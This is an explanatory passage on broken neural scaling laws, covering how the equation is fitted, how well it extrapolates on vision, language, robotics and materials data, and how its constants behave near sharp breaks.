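BNSL has a single input x, so researchers who want to include both model size and data usually combine them into one quantity such as compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* criticises this because the resulting curve does not separate their effects. The paper also says that BNSL only approximately keeps the loss between its limit and the guessing level. This is true when c_0 is free, but with one break, c_0 = 0, and positive b and c_1, the curve stays strictly between a and a + b.

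In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (UNSL), Caballero and colleagues replace x with a product of powers of several inputs. For two inputs and one break, the basic term is

b × x1^(-p1) × x2^(-p2) × (1 + (x1^g1 × x2^g2/d)^|1/f|)^(-f)

In this notation, f corresponds to c_1 f_1 in BNSL. The break occurs where x1^g1 × x2^g2 = d, so its position along one input depends on the value of the other. For example, with g1 = 0.5 and g2 = -0.25, multiplying x2 by 100 multiplies the value of x1 at the break by 10.

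The full formula combines many such terms. Some depend on only one input and describe what happens when that input limits performance, as when a small model has plenty of data. Others describe the harm from overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data) or from a badly chosen setting such as the learning rate (the size of each training update). To keep the error below a ceiling such as the guessing level, the formula adds reciprocals, as in 1/(1/u + 1/v). If u is a constant and v is a power law, this expression is M4 with α = 1.

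The 2026 paper also narrows the role of the free sharpness constant, f. Caballero and colleagues report that changes from falling to rising always seem to follow the sum of two power laws, with c_1 f_1 = -1, rather than the form with free f. They tested this on a small classifier while varying the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the number of training steps. UNSL had an extrapolation error of 0.051, compared with 0.081 for a version with the same number of fitted constants but no additive structure. On the points used for fitting, the errors were much closer, at 0.035 and 0.038. This is the paper's only experiment that tests the rule in isolation.

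If the rule also holds for double descent, it limits which curves are realistic. In the previous section's example, the slope changed by 0.8 at each of two breaks. Producing the upturn with a sum would require f_1 = 1.25. Adding positive terms cannot produce the downturn, but adding reciprocals can, and that would require f_2 = 1.25. With these values, the curve would rise only if the breaks were at least a factor of 39 apart, but in the example they were a factor of 10 apart.

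Caballero and colleagues also compared UNSL with three simpler versions, A1, A2 and A3. A1 is a single product of break factors, and A2 and A3 add progressively more of the full structure. With enough breaks, all four can approximate the same curves, so expressiveness does not explain their differences in extrapolation. The table shows how often each gave the lowest extrapolation error, which two older formulas in the comparison never did.

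| Tasks | A1 | A2 | A3 | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (23) | 8.70% | 8.70% | 21.74% | 60.87% |
| Language (9) | 0% | 11.11% | 0% | 88.89% |

The vision tasks give the fuller comparison because in eight of the nine language tasks, the models saw each piece of training data only once. The overfitting terms therefore dropped out, and UNSL became identical to A3. As a result, the language percentages support A3 almost as much as UNSL.

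## Fitting the equation to data and extrapolating from it

No formula gives the best constants of a BNSL curve directly, so Caballero and colleagues search for them in two steps with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. They first try every combination of candidate values on a coarse grid and keep the one with the smallest misfit. They then pass that combination to a nonlinear least-squares routine, which adjusts all the constants together in small steps until the misfit stops falling.

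The second step only makes changes that reduce the error, so from a poor starting point it can stop at constants that fit better than nearby values but are far from the best. The grid reduces this risk, but its size grows quickly with the number of breaks. With ten candidate values per constant, one break requires a million combinations and two require a billion.

The misfit is the mean of (ln(y + 1) - ln(ŷ + 1))², where ŷ is the value on the fitted curve. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm stable when y is close to zero. To score predictions, Caballero and colleagues use the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which leaves out the 1:

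RMSLE = √(mean of (ln y - ln ŷ)²)

An RMSLE of 0.02 means a typical error of about 2 percent, and 0.2 means about 22 percent. RMSLE and the fitting measure weight points differently. Suppose an error rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the fitted curve is 10 percent too high at both ends. RMSLE weights the two misses equally, but the fitting measure gives the miss at 0.9 26 times as much weight as the one at 0.1. For a curve like this, the points nearest the region to be predicted have the least influence on the fit.

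Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing n, the number of breaks, by setting aside the largest few points available for fitting. They fit curves with different n to the remaining points and keep the n whose curve best predicts the ones set aside. The points used to test the final prediction are larger still and are not used to choose n.

Broken Neural Scaling Laws also allows cropping, which means dropping the points at the smallest scales before the fit. If a curve has a sharp break early on and a gradual one later, the points before the sharp break may not help predict what follows, and a curve with one break can then fit the rest. The set-aside points can also be used to choose where to crop. But sometimes the early points are essential. In one of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the prediction has to rely on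 the points before the break.

### Flexibility and held-out points

BNSL can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, which invites the objection that a close fit explains nothing. Caballero and colleagues reply that a few breaks are usually enough, and that BNSL should be judged by how well it extrapolates. Most of their plots cover the region around a single break, and every plot includes at least one held-out point at a larger x than any point used in the fit.

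The strength of this reply depends on how many points went into each fit. For some language tasks, Caballero and colleagues took published results for GPT-3 models of eight sizes, fitted the equation to the seven smallest, and predicted the largest. The equation has six constants, so a close fit to seven points is weak evidence for it. They write that they chose tasks for which seven points were enough, and that results on many other tasks varied too much between training runs. Their plot for input length has only four points, so the fit used at most three, and infinitely many one-break curves pass through three points.

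The longest extrapolation in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* used OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 and smaller models. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of computer code, although GPT-4 used more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. This is good evidence that a smooth trend can continue far beyond the fitted data, but GPT-4's result was public before the curve was fitted.

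### The original benchmark

A more uniform test used 72 vision curves and 20 language curves from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The vision curves show how the error of image classifiers falls as their training set grows. BNSL had the lowest extrapolation RMSLE on 50 of the 72 vision tasks (69.44 percent), and the next best formula, M4, on 13.89 percent. On the language tasks, BNSL was best on 75 percent, and the next best formulas, M1 and M3, on 10 percent each.

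The results varied between image datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, BNSL was the best on 15 of 18 tasks. On Caltech101, a much smaller collection, it was the outright best on 8 of 18. One of its worst failures there was on MiX/B/16, an MLP-mixer classifier, when the classifier received 25 labelled examples of each kind of object. BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.193, while M1, M2 and M3 all had 0.083. When the same classifier received only 5 examples of each kind, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.019, while M1 to M3 had at least 0.235.

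Caballero and colleagues attribute the Caltech101 failures to fitting data that ended near or before a break, which left too few points for SciPy to distinguish a real break from noise. They judged this by eye and did not test it, for example by adding points.

Win counts don't show how large the errors are. The published errors average 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4 over all 72 vision curves. Five MLP-mixer curves on Caltech101 account for 41 percent of BNSL's total error.

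The average error also depends on who does the fitting. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports an average of 0.0406 for BNSL on the same 72 curves, barely below M4's 0.0415. Its M4 averages almost exactly match the original paper's on each of the four image datasets, which suggests that both papers used the same curves and test points and that only the BNSL fits differed. On ImageNet, BNSL's average error was 0.006 in the original paper and 0.012 in the later one. Much of BNSL's advantage over M4 in average error therefore depends on finding good constants.

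### Sharp breaks and the limit of prediction

The four-digit addition experiment shows how close to a break the data must come before a fit can predict the curve beyond it. Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, which removed most of the noise. They place the break at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included some points from 720 examples or more. The constants in their released code (c1 = 5.66, d = 612.6 and f = 0.059) put the centre of the break at about 613 examples, so 415 is only where the bend begins. With those constants, 94 percent of the slope change is complete at 720 examples, so the fit already included points close to the new, steeper trend.

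To find out how much of this was due to noise, they generated noiseless points from the fitted equation. The fit then needed points only up to 415 examples. Because 415 is well below d = 612.6, the curve there (after subtracting its limit) is just 0.045 percent below the first power law, using the released constants. Noise in real training runs would easily hide that difference.

Sharp breaks give little warning in the height of the curve, just as in its slope. Below a break with c = 1, the curve falls short of the first power law by the fraction

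1 - (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-f)

The table gives this shortfall at a tenth of the break point and at half of it.

| f | x = d/10 | x = d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000001% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 | 42% | 66% |

With f = 0.1, data from halfway to the break would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000 to reveal it. With f = 1, the curve at that point is already a third lower than the first power law. Even a large shortfall can be hard to recognise, because nobody observes the first power law separately. With f = 2, the bend is so gradual that a short stretch of it looks like a straight line with a different slope.

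Caballero and colleagues conclude that when a break is sharp enough, the largest run in the fit must reach a minimum size, no matter how many times runs are repeated. If another sharp break lies far beyond the data, they know of no method that can predict the curve after it. In exact arithmetic, any noise-free stretch of a BNSL curve would determine all its constants, so the limit of 415 in the simulation probably comes from rounding and from the search for constants. With real data, noise limits the fit long before these numerical problems matter.

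*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also uses the equation to define "emergent" behaviour, a term that other researchers apply to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The paper counts any scaling curve with at least one break as emergent, which covers almost every curve it presents, including very gradual ones. An emergent ability in this sense may still be predictable, depending mainly on how sharp the break is and how close the data come to it.

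### Later comparisons on scaling curves

The Bayesian study also tested BNSL on other collections of curves and compared it with NSL-PFN, a new transformer-based method trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some of which have breaks or rising stretches. NSL-PFN takes the first part of a real curve and outputs a probability distribution for each later point, whereas a BNSL fit gives one curve and no measure of uncertainty. The table shows average RMSLE.

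| Curves | BNSL | M4 | NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (72) | 0.0406 | 0.0415 | 0.0280 |
| Language, including small GPT models (44) | 0.0223 | 0.0249 | 0.0194 |
| ColPret language models (192) | 0.0998 | 0.0410 | 0.0271 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.0468 | 0.0910 | 0.0335 |

BNSL's error on double descent was about half that of M4, as expected for a formula whose curve can change direction. On ColPret, the largest collection, it did worse than all four older formulas, even the plain power law, which had an error of 0.073. This is probably because many of those curves can be fitted without a break, so the extra constants fitted noise, but the study does not test this.

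The study also found that BNSL fails in a characteristic way on double descent. If the last fitted points are rising, BNSL's extrapolation rises forever, but the curves in this collection turn down again. NSL-PFN learned to predict this downturn because the artificial curves it was trained on have one too. BNSL can add the final descent only when the fitted data already show it.

BNSL did better in an October 2026 test on robot data. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how a scene changes when a robot acts. They fitted four formulas to 47 checkpoints (saved versions) of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of 33 checkpoints of models with 4 or 8 billion. They tested on recordings of a real robot arm from the DROID dataset and on simulated kitchens from RoboCasa. The table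 gives each formula's mean absolute prediction error in thousandths.

| Formula | Constants | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a limit | 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified Neural Scaling Laws | 19 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL roughly halved the error of the power law with a limit, but the second-order power law did better with two fewer constants. That formula is

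L = E + A C^(α - γ ln C)

where L is the model's error, C is training compute and E is the limit. The local slope, α - 2γ ln C, changes steadily instead of moving from one fixed value to another. In the RoboCasa fit, it goes from about -0.11 at the smallest compute to -0.47 at the largest. The formula cannot describe a whole scaling curve, since with these constants the error would rise with compute below about 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Over the range that Zholus and colleagues measured, a steadily steepening line was enough. All the DROID errors were also small in absolute terms: one thousandth is less than half a percent of the quantity being predicted.

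### Two different uses of broken power laws

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists errors for 10 language tasks. BNSL had a lower error than a logistic curve, a simple S-shaped formula, on 4 of them, and the two methods' average errors over the 10 tasks were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. BNSL had the lowest error of all the methods on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other nine tasks, a neural network that Hu and Pan's team had trained specifically to predict scaling had the lowest error.

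Hu and colleagues used BNSL to convert a language model's average loss into its accuracy on a task, so these figures do not measure how well BNSL extends a curve to larger x. For each task, they fitted one curve to many complete training runs, then applied it to new runs using the true loss at each later checkpoint. The errors of BNSL and the logistic curve were about four times as high for new model families as for repeats of familiar runs. This shows that the relation between loss and accuracy differs between families, which would be a problem for any fixed curve.

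Broken power laws have also been useful for describing data. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained three versions of a neural network to predict how metals respond to light, using datasets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials. As the datasets grew, the fitted slope steepened from between -0.15 and -0.18 to between -0.38 and -0.42, with breaks at about 27,000 to 52,000 materials. When the team varied the number of parameters instead, a power law with a limit fitted best.

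Großmann and colleagues chose between formulas with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The winner for dataset size had only three constants:

L = (D_c/D)^α2 × (1 + D_c/D)^(α1 - α2)

In BNSL terms, this equation has one break at D_c, a limit of zero, and f fixed at 1. It also ties b to the break point, so that the two straight segments meet where the loss L is 1. The fitted position of the break therefore depends on the height of the curve as well as on where it bends. The full BNSL equation could not have been used in this comparison, because with six constants and seven data points, the score's formula divides by zero.

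With f = 1, the middle 80 percent of the slope change takes an 81-fold increase in data, but the experiment covered only a 64-fold range. For one network, the fitted slope goes from -0.16 at the smallest dataset to -0.35 at the largest, so the final slope of -0.42 is an extrapolation. The steepening is clearer than the exact slopes, and it depends on model size. Networks with about a million parameters followed a single power law, and the break returned in larger ones.

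### When the constants lose their meaning

A curve can predict well even when its constants don't describe a recognisable break. For DROID, Zholus and colleagues obtained d = 3.15 × 10^19 FLOPs and f = 0.651, which describe an ordinary break near the smallest training runs. For RoboCasa, they obtained d = 2.60 × 10^36, f = 3.11 and c f = 7.9 × 10^4. Their largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, so the fitted break is at more than ten trillion times that compute. Dividing c f by f gives c ≈ 25,000, which would make the slope after the break steeper than -25,000.

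The constants make more sense together. Throughout the experiment, (x/d)^(1/f) is tiny, reaching only 0.00005 at the largest run. For such a small number, ln(1 + u) is almost exactly u, so

(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c f) ≈ exp(-c f (x/d)^(1/f))

This is a stretched exponential, a curve that falls exponentially in a power of x. With the RoboCasa constants, it becomes

exp(-(x/x*)^0.32), where x* = d × (c f)^(-f) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs

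The scale x* lies inside the measured range, unlike d. The factor falls from 0.78 at the smallest run to 0.023 at the largest, and the approximation is accurate to within 0.01 percent over that range.

Only f and x* affect the curve in this regime, so the data cannot determine d and the product c f separately. Multiplying c f by 10 and d by about 1,290 (10^3.11) leaves x* unchanged and gives practically the same curve at every measured point, but moves the break to 3.3 × 10^39 FLOPs. Zholus and colleagues used repeated random starts and a light penalty on large constants, but the fit still ended up in this regime.

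The RoboCasa prediction still had the second-lowest error of the four, 0.0018. This accuracy supports the shape of the curve between 2 × 10^19 and 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, but it is no reason to expect a change in the robot models at 10^36 FLOPs.
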